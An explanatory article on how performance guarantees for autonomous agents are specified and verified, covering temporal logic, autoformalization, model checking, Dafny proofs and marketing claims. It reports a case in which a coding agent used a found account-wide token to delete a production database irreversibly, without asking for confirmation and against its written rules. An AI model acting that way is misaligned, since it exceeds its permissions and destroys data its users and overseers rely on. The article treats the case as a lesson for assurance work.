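# Performance guarantees for autonomous agents: how they are made, what they cover and how to judge them

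## What a performance guarantee for an autonomous agent says

A performance guarantee for an autonomous agent is a statement, made before the agent starts work, of how well it will do its task or what it will never do in the process. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step, such as a driverless car, an inspection drone or a program that repairs code or answers customers. Arkin, Lyons and colleagues, who were building a verification tool for military robots, use "performance guarantee" more narrowly in *Getting it Right the First Time*. For them, it is a number or distribution that expresses the chance that a particular program on a particular robot completes its mission in a particular environment.

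People need a guarantee in advance because they can't always rely on watching the agent and correcting it. Some failures are too serious to learn from. Arkin and colleagues considered a robot that searches a basement for a biological weapon, where a second attempt may not be possible. Other failures happen before anyone can step in. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) report a rough rating of several robots and vehicles by how quickly a person would have to take over on request. Some scored 5 out of 5 and others 1 or 2.

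With software, the time can shrink to nothing. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that rental firms had no access to customer records and bookings during an outage of more than 30 hours. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent met a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted a storage volume to fix it, with no request for confirmation. Much of the detail comes only from Crane, but the cloud provider, Railway, confirms the main events. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that the agent found an access token on the user's machine, that the token gave authority over the whole account, and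 that Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once. Railway later recovered the data.

PocketOS had several real protections that resembled a guarantee, but each applied to a slightly different case from the one that occurred. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands, but the rule that Crane published concerned commands to git, a version-control tool, and the agent used a different route. Railway had tests. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, its chief executive replied to Crane, "We have evals for this." Railway's dashboard also kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but the programming interface did not.

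### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose the supplier of a hospital delivery robot writes: "Release 3.2 of the robot fails on fewer than 5% of trips in the corridors of buildings A and B. A trip fails if the parcel does not reach the right ward within ten minutes. We infer this bound, at 95% confidence, from 400 trips, 12 of which failed. We assume that the lifts work and that staff keep the floor markers clean. If the failure rate exceeds 5% in any month, we refund that month's fee." Each part of this guarantee serves a purpose.

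The guaranteed property is that the robot delivers the parcel to the right ward within ten minutes. Without the time limit, a delivery that took a week would also count as a success.

The exact version matters because an update can make a true statement false or a false one true. For example, "You can undo a deletion for 48 hours" was false of Railway's programming interface when the agent called it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, records the change that made it true.

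A guarantee also states its operating conditions: the places, inputs, users and loads it covers. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within carefully defined conditions of this kind, and they regard these limits as sensible engineering. Problems arise when the agent leaves those conditions and nobody notices. A position paper on agents built from language models, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), therefore calls for a separate layer of software to check, before execution, whether the agent is in "a world in which we are certified to act".

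The strength of the claim is how often it allows a failure, such as "never" or "on fewer than 5% of trips". The same position paper points out that the verdict on any single input is yes or no, and that probability applies only to a population of inputs. For example, an urgent parcel either reaches a nurse in time or doesn't, while the 5% limit applies to the whole run of trips.

Assumptions are easy to confuse with operating conditions. A user can usually see whether the robot is in building A. The assumptions are whatever the argument for the guarantee takes as given, and the user may have no way to check them. Arkin and colleagues show how much can hang on this. Their guarantee for a robot's program is conditional on everything else working, so the chance that the whole mission succeeds is a product:

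P(mission succeeds) = P(program finishes in time, given that the rest works) × P(the rest works)

"The rest" is the robot's hardware, its other software, the communication link and the human operator. As an invented example, if each of these four works with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the second factor is 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. With a program guaranteed at 0.95, the mission then has about a 0.84 chance of success, not the 0.95 a buyer might assume, and even a perfect program could not raise it above 0.89.

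The last part of the guarantee is the remedy, such as a refund, a repair or a restored database. The guarantee should include one because whoever suffers a loss may otherwise have to bear it. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, warns that a cyber policy may not pay when a firm's own agent deletes records with valid credentials, since there was no attacker.

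Marketing claims leave most of this out. Workado, a US company, advertised a tool that detects AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The tool takes no actions, so it isn't an agent, but companies sell agents with the same kind of claim. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the claim covered all types of text from generative AI programs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the complaint's explanation that the underlying model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles and that Workado had not tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text its users typically submit. The claim therefore misrepresented the conditions under which the tool was accurate. It also omitted the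 tool's version, the number of test texts, any assumptions and any remedy.

Even the property, accuracy, is vague, because it combines two kinds of error. If a detector with 98% accuracy checks 1,000 student essays, 50 of them written by AI, it makes 20 mistakes. These could be 20 honest students accused or 20 of the 50 AI essays missed. With agents, it can also be unclear whether the percentage refers to steps or tasks. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes about 61% of tasks that take 50 steps, if every step must go right and errors are independent (0.99⁵⁰). "99% accurate" could describe either this agent or one that fails a single task in a hundred.

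### What can stand behind the claim

The FTC's order against Workado bars the company from making claims about effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Evidence about agents comes in several kinds, which support quite different conclusions. The table also lists the contractual promise, which companies often offer instead of evidence.

| Backing | What it consists of | What a user may conclude | What stays open |
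|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A demonstration that the property holds in every case a model allows | The property holds every time, as long as the real system matches the model | Whether it does match, and whether this was the right property |
| Model-based probability | A calculation from the agent's program and a model of its surroundings, before any trial | If the model is right, this mission has about this chance of success | Errors in the model and in the numbers fed into it |
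| Statistical bound | Trials of the system, with a limit on the failure rate and a confidence level | The failure rate is probably below the limit, for cases like those in the trials | Any single case, and cases of a new kind |
| Record of past performance | Results with earlier users or earlier versions | The agent has done this well for others | Whether the new user's cases resemble theirs, and who did the counting |
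| Contractual promise | An obligation to pay or repair | Who owes what after a failure | How often failures will happen |

A proof is the strongest of these, but its value depends largely on whether the method behind it is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true, given its assumptions. A sound method can still fail to confirm a true property. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to every action, and a gatekeeper program runs the action only if the proof is correct. The gatekeeper refuses even a harmless hotel booking if its proof is faulty, so while "verified" supports a conclusion about the action, "not verified" does not settle whether the action is safe.

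Soundness also needs evidence. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) sorts the conditions on which a guarantee depends by the evidence for them: mathematical proof, data, a recorded decision by someone with authority, or engineering judgement backed by reviews and tests. Only a proof fully establishes a condition. Testing a verifier on examples supports its soundness but does not prove it. A guarantee advertised as "proof" therefore usually depends on some conditions with weaker evidence, and a careful supplier identifies them.

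The other weakness of both proofs and model-based probabilities is that the model may not match reality. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm meant to grasp space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it and checked them by proof, in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the actual hardware.

Commercial agents often come with performance records and contracts, neither of which requires mathematics. For example, Intercom publishes its own record for its customer-service agent, Fin. The product page says that Fin resolves an average of 76% of conversations across customers, up from 30% at launch. That average doesn't predict the rate for any one customer. Lightspeed, which the same page presents as a success, reports that Fin resolves up to 65%, 11 points below the average.

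The page also promises $1 million to customers with over 250,000 conversations a month if Fin resolves less than 65%. The offer is some evidence of performance, since a company that expected to pay often would presumably not make it. But a company can also build the payouts into its prices. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) offers a separate refund, which is a good remedy but does not depend on any property of the agent. New customers who use the agent for at least 250 paid conversations can reclaim what they spent on it within 90 days, up to $1 million, "no questions asked".

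### Meeting the specification, meeting the need

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains verification with the question "did I build the system right?" Verification checks the agent against its specification, the exact statement of what the agent must do or must never do. Validation checks whether the specification describes what the user needs, which verification cannot establish, however thorough it is.

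In the running example of Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. Under the contract, commitments never exceed 2,000 euros, the passport goes only to the designated consulate, and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A language model with a fixed prompt produces the ratings from photos and reviews, and both parties agree in advance to accept them as true. The system can then prove that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the family will like the hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues concede more generally that enforcement cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong.

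PocketOS is a more painful example of the same point. A flawless verifier could have certified that the agent ran no destructive git command, and Crane would still have lost his database.

A specification can also go wrong by only ruling out harm. Suppose the travel agent does nothing for 30 days. It spends no money, shows the passport to nobody and books no bad hotel, so it satisfies all three clauses. The family gets back the 300-euro fee it deposited but doesn't get a holiday. Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property (both can be stated exactly in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time). A switched-off machine can often satisfy a guarantee made up only of safety properties.

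An autonomous system is often, but not always, safe when it does nothing. Farrell and colleagues call a system passively safe if it remains safe when it performs no actions. A parked delivery robot more or less meets this definition, but a drone in a mine shaft does not. In one of their case studies, the engineers had to assure a manoeuvre that brings the drone back and lands it when the signal fails.

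Where both kinds of requirement apply, they tend to conflict. Arkin and colleagues give a simple example in which a faster robot is more likely to finish in time but less likely to finish safely. One way to account for both requirements is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. Suppose one agent completes 60 tasks out of 100, declines the rest and breaks no rules, while another completes 90 and breaks a rule in 15 of them. Their safe success rates are 60% and 75%. The second agent is probably the better choice if the rule is about politeness, but not if it is about deleting databases. The safe success rate therefore has to be used with a separate limit on violations.

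### Parts that learned their behaviour from data

All of this is harder when the agent contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. If a robot's hand-written program contains the line "stop when an obstacle is closer than two metres", an engineer can read it and a tool can check it for every possible distance. A neural network that detects pedestrians instead has a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusted until the network's outputs agreed with labelled pictures, and nobody can read these weights as rules.

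Skipping the rules and verifying the behaviour directly would require an exact definition of the task, and nobody has one for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Farrell and colleagues count "avoid collisions with pedestrians" among the properties that are difficult even to define for a learning system, along with "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate". They call for new specification languages that could describe components that are known to be wrong some of the time but are reliable with some probability, at least on data similar to the training data. If the FTC is right, Workado's detector failed that last condition.

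Agents built on language models add another difficulty. Their rules are often written down as instructions in plain English, but these are inputs to the model, and nothing forces the output to comply. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that training makes compliance more likely but say it cannot guarantee it. The PocketOS agent had its rules in writing before the deletion, and afterwards it produced a message listing the ones it had broken.

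Engineers accept this because learned components scale to tasks for which nobody can write the rules. The drawback has affected which systems assurance work has covered so far. Farrell and colleagues tabulate eleven case studies of autonomous systems, from a triage assistant to a robot butler, and machine learning is "not central" in eight of them.

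## Writing the promise as a property that can be checked

Suppose a shop writes these requirements for a software agent that will handle refunds: "The agent may refund up to 200 dollars only after an identity check. Above that, it needs human approval. It should settle 95% of eligible requests within ten minutes." Everyone in the shop understands them, but a program can't check them yet because they don't specify what counts as an identity check, whose approval is enough or when the ten minutes start.

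### Events, thresholds and conditions

To close these gaps, the shop has to replace each phrase with something its systems record. An "identity check" might mean that the customer knew an order number or typed in a code from a text message. Read literally, it could even include a check that the customer failed. If the shop chooses the code, the event *check* occurs when the login service logs a correct one. Robot builders do the same with physical quantities. In one case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a robot may hand table legs to a person only if the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all right. These conditions are much easier to check than "the person is ready".

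Sometimes the software records no event that matches a phrase in the promise. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system for turning English rules into logic, reports that for rules from driving law, the main limitation is a lack of vocabulary for observable facts. If the shop's software doesn't record which refund a manager approved, the shop has to change the software before it can check the promise, whichever logic it uses.

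Thresholds also need precise definitions. The 200-dollar limit could apply to each refund, each order or each customer. The shop applies it to each refund, which is easiest to check but, as shown later, is a mistake. Time is measured from when the customer asks for the refund to when the payment service confirms the payment. A refusal doesn't stop the timing, because the promise covers only eligible requests and an agent that immediately refused every request would otherwise always meet the time limit.

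The operating conditions come next. Each one is useful only if someone can tell, for a given request, whether it was met. A condition such as "at most 200 conversations at once" can be checked, unlike "normal load". The shop might add that the chat is in English, the order is less than 30 days old and the code service is working.

The shop should attach these conditions only to the ten-minute promise, which it can reasonably suspend when the code service is down. The two rules should apply whether or not the conditions are met. Suspending the identity rule would be unreasonable, because the agent can always comply by paying nothing.

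Conditions can also leave a promise covering only a small share of requests. Refunds above 200 dollars wait for a human, so the supplier may want to exclude them from the 95% target. Suppose it also excludes requests made at night or on weekends, and 400 of 1,000 eligible requests remain. The supplier then keeps its promise by settling 380 requests in time, which is 38% of the original 1,000. A buyer should ask what share of last year's requests would have met the conditions.

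### The two rules in temporal logic

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safe agent plan using temporal logic, the notation for statements about time. The linear form of this logic, LTL, suits the refund rules. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, a list of steps with the events that occur at each step. A conversation ends, so the shop needs LTLf, the version for finite traces. The survey also uses LTLf, because plans are finite.

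Let *small* be the payment of a refund of at most 200 dollars and *large* the payment of a bigger one. Let *approve* be a manager's approval. The identity rule is then

¬small W check

and the approval rule, for every refund request i, is

¬largeᵢ W approveᵢ

The sign ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until". The statement to the left of W must be true at every step until the one on its right becomes true, or to the end if that never happens. The identity rule therefore reads "no small refund until the customer has passed the check". The ordinary "until", U, would also require the check to happen at some point, so the agent would break the rule if a customer only asked about opening hours. The subscript i ties each approval to its own request. Without it, a manager's approval of 250 dollars would permit every later refund in the conversation.

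| What the log shows | Identity rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then a refund of 150 dollars | holds | holds |
| Refund of 150 dollars, then a check | broken | holds |
| Approval of request 6, then 500 dollars paid on request 7 | holds | broken |
| Approval of request 7, then 500 dollars paid on it, no check | holds | holds |
| A question about opening hours | holds | holds |

The fourth row is a problem. The agent has paid 500 dollars to someone whose identity nobody checked, and both rules hold. The shop's English allows this reading as well, although presumably nobody wanted it. The repair is to write the identity rule as

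¬(small ∨ large) W check

where ∨ means "or". A program can test these formulas against a log. For hand-written software, it can also test them against every sequence of events that the code allows, as the next section explains.

### Why the speed promise needs a probability

LTL can come close to the third promise with

G(request → F paid)

G means "at every step", → means "if … then" and F means "now or at some later step", so the formula requires payment to follow every eligible request eventually, with no time limit. Extensions of LTL add a deadline, written F≤10 for ten minutes, but this makes the formula too strict. A single request that takes twelve minutes makes it false, while the shop's promise allows one late request in twenty. Changing the deadline won't fix this, because the 95%, like the delivery robot's 5%, applies to the whole run of requests.

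A logic with probabilities can express it. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), one of the languages that Dantas and colleagues list, the promise for an eligible request, with one step per minute, is

P≥0.95 [F≤10 paid]

or "the probability of payment within ten minutes is at least 0.95". To check this, someone needs either a model that supplies the probabilities or a set of trials.

The shop also has to decide whether it wants a probability or a monthly count. Suppose 1,000 eligible requests arrive in a month, each with an independent chance of exactly 0.95 of being paid on time. The agent satisfies the formula, yet in nearly half of months it will be late more than 50 times and miss a monthly target of 95%. If the chance were 0.96, it would miss the target in about one month in twenty.

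### Leaving the translation to a language model

Few companies employ anyone who can write these formulas. A language model can write them instead, but they may not match what was asked for. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave models English descriptions of small planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, and asked for each task in PDDL, a standard language for planning software. Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the description. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 27B with extra training on such tasks, matched it 34.2% of the time.

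Planning software can't detect this kind of error. If the text describes turning two towers of blocks upside down but the formal goal specifies one tall tower, the software will find a valid plan for the wrong task. Part of the low score, though, came from the models repeatedly adding object types that weren't in the supplied definitions. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions. In 2026, Dantas and colleagues cited the 24.8% and 34.2% figures as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents, but the figures describe models that are now several generations old.

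Recent results look far better, at least on clear sentences. The system in *NeuroSTAR* translated 96.4% and 100% of the requirements correctly on two strictly filtered test sets. The filtering removed 48.43% of the data in the existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, and it would probably have removed the shop's "identity check" too. Most likely, current systems translate well when a sentence has only one meaning, which a great many sentences do not.

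Errors that remain can be hard to see. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied formulas that run without error and produce the expected verdict but mean something else, for example because a "greater than" has become a "less than". They scored several detection methods by the chance that a method ranks a correct formula above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The verdict alone provably scores 0.5, because it can't separate two formulas that produce the same verdict. Translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original reached only 0.578 on one set of examples. Singh and colleagues also trained a model to detect these errors, which reached 0.961 on a larger set. That is a good score, but the model is itself learned and still makes mistakes.

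In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out that a rule for enforcement may safely be too strict, while a fact that others rely on may safely be too weak. For example, a model might take the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" to require certificates from both sides plus a signed token, only the certificates, or any valid credential. Their method uses a logic solver to sort these candidates by strength. It then moves from the strictest towards weaker ones, asking a language model at each step whether the newly admitted cases still satisfy the sentence. A wrong "no" makes the rule stricter than necessary, but only a wrong "yes" lets a violation through.

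Experts judged the results for 20 security properties of Amazon's cloud. The most common candidate was unsafe in five cases, and the one a language model picked as most consistent with the rest was unsafe in two. The new method produced no unsafe results. This is encouraging, but 20 cases is a small sample, and a less thorough review of 152 further statements found three unsafe choices. Acar and Goldweber also accept that no proof can show that a formula captures the meaning of an English sentence.

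A person therefore has to check the result, and some tools make that easier. *nl2spec* (2023) links each part of a formula to the words it came from. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a tool that formalizes medical-device requirements several times, because disagreement between the versions exposes hidden ambiguity. Another option is to restrict the English, as the engineers of the space-debris robot did by writing their requirements in FRET, a tool that accepts only certain sentence forms, each with a fixed temporal meaning. Templates in general limit what one can express, as Quansah and Bonnah point out in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026).

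### What Amazon's "up to 99%" measures

Amazon sells a translation service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, which turns a company's policy document into formal rules and compares a chatbot's answers with them. AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and still claimed "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). That month, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues told startups in *Prove It, Part 1* (2026) that there is "no confidence interval" when such a system declares an output valid.

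AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), gives no definition or dataset for its 99% figure. The closest match is in a paper by Amazon researchers An, Bayless and colleagues, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which reports 99.4% "soundness". The paper uses "soundness" to mean the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, whereas a sound proof method allows no wrong approvals at all.

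The test consisted of 563 questions with answers, each run three times, which makes 1,689 decisions. In 1,131 of them the answer was correct. The checker approved 179 answers, of which 169 were correct and 10 were not:

soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

recall = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker approved. "Accuracy at detecting correct responses" should mean recall, which was about 15%, not 99%. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. About one approval in 18 was wrong. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they report recall beside it. The advertised 99% appears to come from the soundness measure. This is an inference, but no other figure in the paper for the product's standard setting is close to 99%.

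The product is still useful. No human had corrected the formal rules used in the test. When people spent several hours correcting the rules for one airline's refund policy, wrong approvals fell from two to none and recall rose from 25% to 45.5% on a 62-item test suite. Some of the test questions written by people had guided the corrections, so these results may somewhat overstate the gain. A shop may also accept low recall, since it can send unapproved answers to an employee.

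The logic itself can catch errors that language models miss. In an example from the paper, a park charges seniors 32.50 dollars in the low season, or 35.75 with tax, so a chatbot tells a senior with 35.40 dollars that it isn't enough. But the park also sells discounted credits, and the senior can get in for about 35.34 dollars by combining credits with cash. The solver found this combination, while two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

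AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two steps. Language models first translate the question and answer into logic, and this translation "may contain errors". A solver then compares the translation with the rules, and only this step is mathematically sound. The rules also come from a language model's translation of the policy document. The service gives each translation a confidence score, but a score of 1.0 means that all the models' translations matched, and matching translations can all contain the same error.

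A "valid" result also covers only what the rules have variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The checks may find this valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. The same page is a good example of how to state operating conditions plainly. It states that the checks support only US English and complete responses, don't protect against malicious input, and report problems without blocking anything.

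The shop can avoid much of the difficulty by checking the refund agent's payment requests instead of its sentences. A payment request already contains the amount as a number, so nobody has to translate it. Buliani and colleagues describe a separate Amazon product that checks each such request against written rules before it goes through.

### Specifications that pass and mean nothing

A formally specified rule can hold only because the situation it covers never arose. Suppose the shop tests the approval rule on 10,000 conversations and finds no violations, but the refund tool in the test system couldn't pay more than 200 dollars. There were no large refunds, so the rule held automatically. The shop can check for this by replacing the rule with a stricter one, "no large refund ever", or G ¬large. If that passes too, the original result is no evidence that the agent gets approval for large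 refunds. With logs, it is enough to count how often the event that triggers the rule occurred.

The opposite mistake is to write a rule without an "if" part. AWS warns that a bare statement such as "eligible for parental leave" is treated as true of every employee. Any question about an ineligible employee then comes back as "impossible".

A rule can also miss an error because it only restates the code. Suppose the programmer stores the limit in a setting called LIMIT, and the specification reads "no refund above LIMIT without approval". If someone types 2,000 instead of 200, the agent can pay out a 1,900-dollar refund without approval and the check still passes, because the rule and the code use the same wrong setting. Testers can find such gaps by planting errors on purpose, such as changing the limit, reversing a "less than" or deleting the approval step, and seeing whether the check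 fails. It is also wise to have someone who hasn't seen the code write the rules from the shop's policy.

Missing cases are the hardest to find, because there is no formula to inspect. They usually come to light through a complaint about a conversation in which the agent broke no rule. For example, the shop's limit applies to "each refund", so a customer who wants 450 dollars can ask for 150 three times without a manager hearing about it. The shop can fix this by applying the limit to the total refunded per order.

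The shop can find such gaps before a customer does by using a solver to generate examples of what the rules permit, such as "more than 200 dollars paid on one order without approval", and having a person judge them. Amazon's service generates scenarios for this purpose. Plain descriptions also help. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in ordinary words which requests an access policy allows. In the paper's user study, the tool raised the accuracy of people reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest task.

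Testing cases that the rules should permit is just as important. In the airline policy, a general rule denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. The automatic translation failed to connect this rule to its exceptions, which came later in the document. When An and colleagues tested the case of a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board, that rule and the exception contradicted each other, and the checker returned "impossible".

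### Promises that resist a formula

Some promises, such as truthfulness, can't be adequately expressed as a formula, so suppliers have to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the real aim. To check truthfulness directly, a program would need a formal record of all the relevant facts. Suppliers usually check agreement with a document instead, as in Amazon's checks, but an answer that agrees with the document can still be false if the document is wrong or out of date. The supplier should therefore promise that answers agree with, for example, "refund policy version 12", rather than that they are truthful.

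Good advice is harder still, since it depends on what the customer wants and often on what happens later. HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an AWS article, rules out automated reasoning for subjective decisions that need human judgment. A hospital triage assistant among the case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* is a sensible compromise. It applies rules that clinicians specified and other people can examine, and a clinician makes the final judgment.

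The requirement "recognise a pedestrian" is usually rewritten as "agree with human labels on a set of test pictures", so the promise covers only those pictures and others like them. Another approach is to skip recognition and set a limit on the outcome. In a warehouse competition described in the same report, engineers monitored the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator, which is easy to put into a formula. But the warehouse was simulated, so software could read the operator's position directly. A car on a real street has to detect a pedestrian before it can measure the distance.

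## Proving properties of the hand-written decision software

The refund agent has two parts. A language model reads the customer's messages and proposes the next action, and an ordinary program around the model records identity checks, forwards requests to managers and calls the payment service. Programmers wrote this program by hand, so a tool can work out what it might do in every case.

### Exploring every state

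The most direct way to prove a property of the decision software is model checking. Suppose the program stores four yes-or-no facts about a request: whether the customer has passed the identity check, whether a manager has approved the refund, whether the amount is above 200 dollars and whether the agent has issued the refund. Each combination of answers is a state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states. In five of them the agent has broken a rule, either by issuing a refund before the customer passed the identity check or by issuing one above 200 dollars without a manager's approval.

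A model checker checks whether the program can reach any of those five states. It starts from the states in which a conversation can begin, applies every event that the code allows and adds each new state to a list. Here there are two starting states, a small request and a large request, each with nothing else done. The first event adds three states, because the customer can pass the check on either request or a manager can approve the large one. A second event adds two more (a paid small request, and a large request with both check and approval), and a third adds one (a paid large request). No further event produces a new state, so the program can reach eight of the 16 states, and none of them breaks a rule.

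This is a proof, but only about a program with these facts and these events. The shop's chat also lets a customer move to another account by typing one of its order numbers, and the model leaves this out. To include it, the shop adds the event and a fifth fact: whether the customer passed the check for the account that is now open. There are now 32 states, of which the program can reach 13. In two of them, the agent has paid a refund on an account for which the customer never passed a check. The model checker prints a path to one of them:

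| Event | Check on record | Check was for the open account | Refund issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for 150 dollars | no | no | no |
| Customer enters the right code | yes | yes | no |
| Customer switches to another account | yes | no | no |
| Agent pays | yes | no | yes |

The code records only that a check took place, and a switch of accounts leaves that record alone. The shop's LTL rule misses the problem too, since a check does come before the refund. The rule has to name the account, just as the approval rule names the request:

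¬refundₖ W checkₖ, for every account k

The shop repairs the code by clearing the check whenever the account changes. It also clears any approval, which would otherwise carry over in the same way. Then it reruns the whole search, because a repair can introduce new errors. The program now reaches eight of the 32 states, and none of them breaks a rule.

The model must also match the code. In *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues point out that engineers commonly rewrite robot software by hand in a verification language, and that the rewritten version may differ from the software that runs. A tool that reads the program itself is safer, where one exists.

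### Keeping the number of states manageable

Every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Forty facts give 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. A checker that handles a million states per second would need up to 13 days to check them, and up to 36 years with 50 facts. Forty facts is few, since a single whole number often takes 32 bits of memory, and each bit is a yes-or-no fact.

The main remedy is abstraction, leaving out detail that the rules don't depend on. The shop's model already does this by recording only whether the amount is above 200 dollars. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a satellite controller with a separate component for abstraction. It translates readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into facts such as "a thruster is broken", and the decision software uses only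 the facts. A suitable abstraction allows everything the real system can do and usually some things it can't, so checking it may raise false alarms but won't miss a violation.

Other remedies change how the checker searches. It can describe a large set of states with one formula and explore them all in a single step. It can also check the parts of a system separately and combine the results. Or it can stop after a fixed number of events, such as 20, which finds many errors quickly but proves nothing about later events.

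### Proving with invariants

Suppose the shop now applies its 200-dollar limit to the total refunded per order. A state-by-state search is poorly suited to checking this, because the total can take very many values and the number of payments isn't fixed. A deductive proof can cover all these cases with one argument. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, supports such proofs. The programmer adds logical statements to the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove them.

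The programmer gives the payment procedure a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. Let t be the total refunded so far and x the new payment:

precondition: x > 0, the customer has passed the check, and either t + x ≤ 200 or a manager has approved the order

postcondition: the new total is t + x

The programmer then states an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves:

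t ≤ 200, or a manager has approved the order

At the start t is 0, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds before some payment. The precondition guarantees that t + x is at most 200 or that there is an approval, and the postcondition makes t + x the new total, so the invariant still holds afterwards. By induction it holds after any number of payments of any size. The customer who asks for 150 dollars three times gets the first payment, but the second would raise the total to 300 dollars, so it needs a manager's approval.

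Loops work the same way. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) illustrates this with a Dafny program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The invariant is that the sum is i(i + 1)/2 after i passes. Dafny must prove that the invariant holds before the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the specified result when the loop ends.

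However, the shop's repaired code clears an approval when the customer switches accounts. If the agent has already paid 450 dollars on the order with approval, the switch leaves t above 200 with no approval. The invariant is then false, although nobody broke a rule. Dafny would reject the program until the programmer kept approvals permanently with their orders or found a better invariant.

### Letting the language model return anything

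The program acts on what the language model proposes, so a proof about the program has to assume something about the model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes only that the model returns a value of the permitted type, and represents it as a procedure without any code. For the refund agent, the type might allow four actions: send a reply, ask for the code, ask a manager, or pay x dollars on order n. The verifier must prove that the rules hold for every possible sequence of these actions, including sequences that a competent model would not produce.

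This shows the need for checks that a programmer might not think of. If x can be any whole number, the model might return a payment of −1,000 dollars. A program that didn't check for this would lower t to −1,000 and could then pay out 1,150 dollars while t was only 150. The precondition x > 0 forbids negative payments, but since the model could return any number, Dafny won't accept the program until the code tests x before calling the payment procedure.

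The main advantage of this approach is that the result doesn't depend on the model's quality. The shop can switch to a cheaper model, or a customer can trick the model with a message, and the payment rules still hold. Moon and Varshney used the approach to verify PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Their proof covers rules about the actions that pass through the framework, but not whether what the AI writes is true. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a comparable proof in Lean, another proof tool. That proof is about the interpreter that calls the language model, so the guarantee applies to every agent written in the paper's small programming language.

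However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the task gets done. A model that answers every message with "please wait" also returns only permitted values, so nobody can prove from this assumption that an eligible customer ever gets a refund. The shop can only prove progress that the hand-written program brings about without the model's help. For example, the program could pass any request that is still open after ten minutes to an employee. The rules also allow bad decisions, since a model could pay 200 dollars to every customer who passes the check and asks for that amount without breaking either rule.

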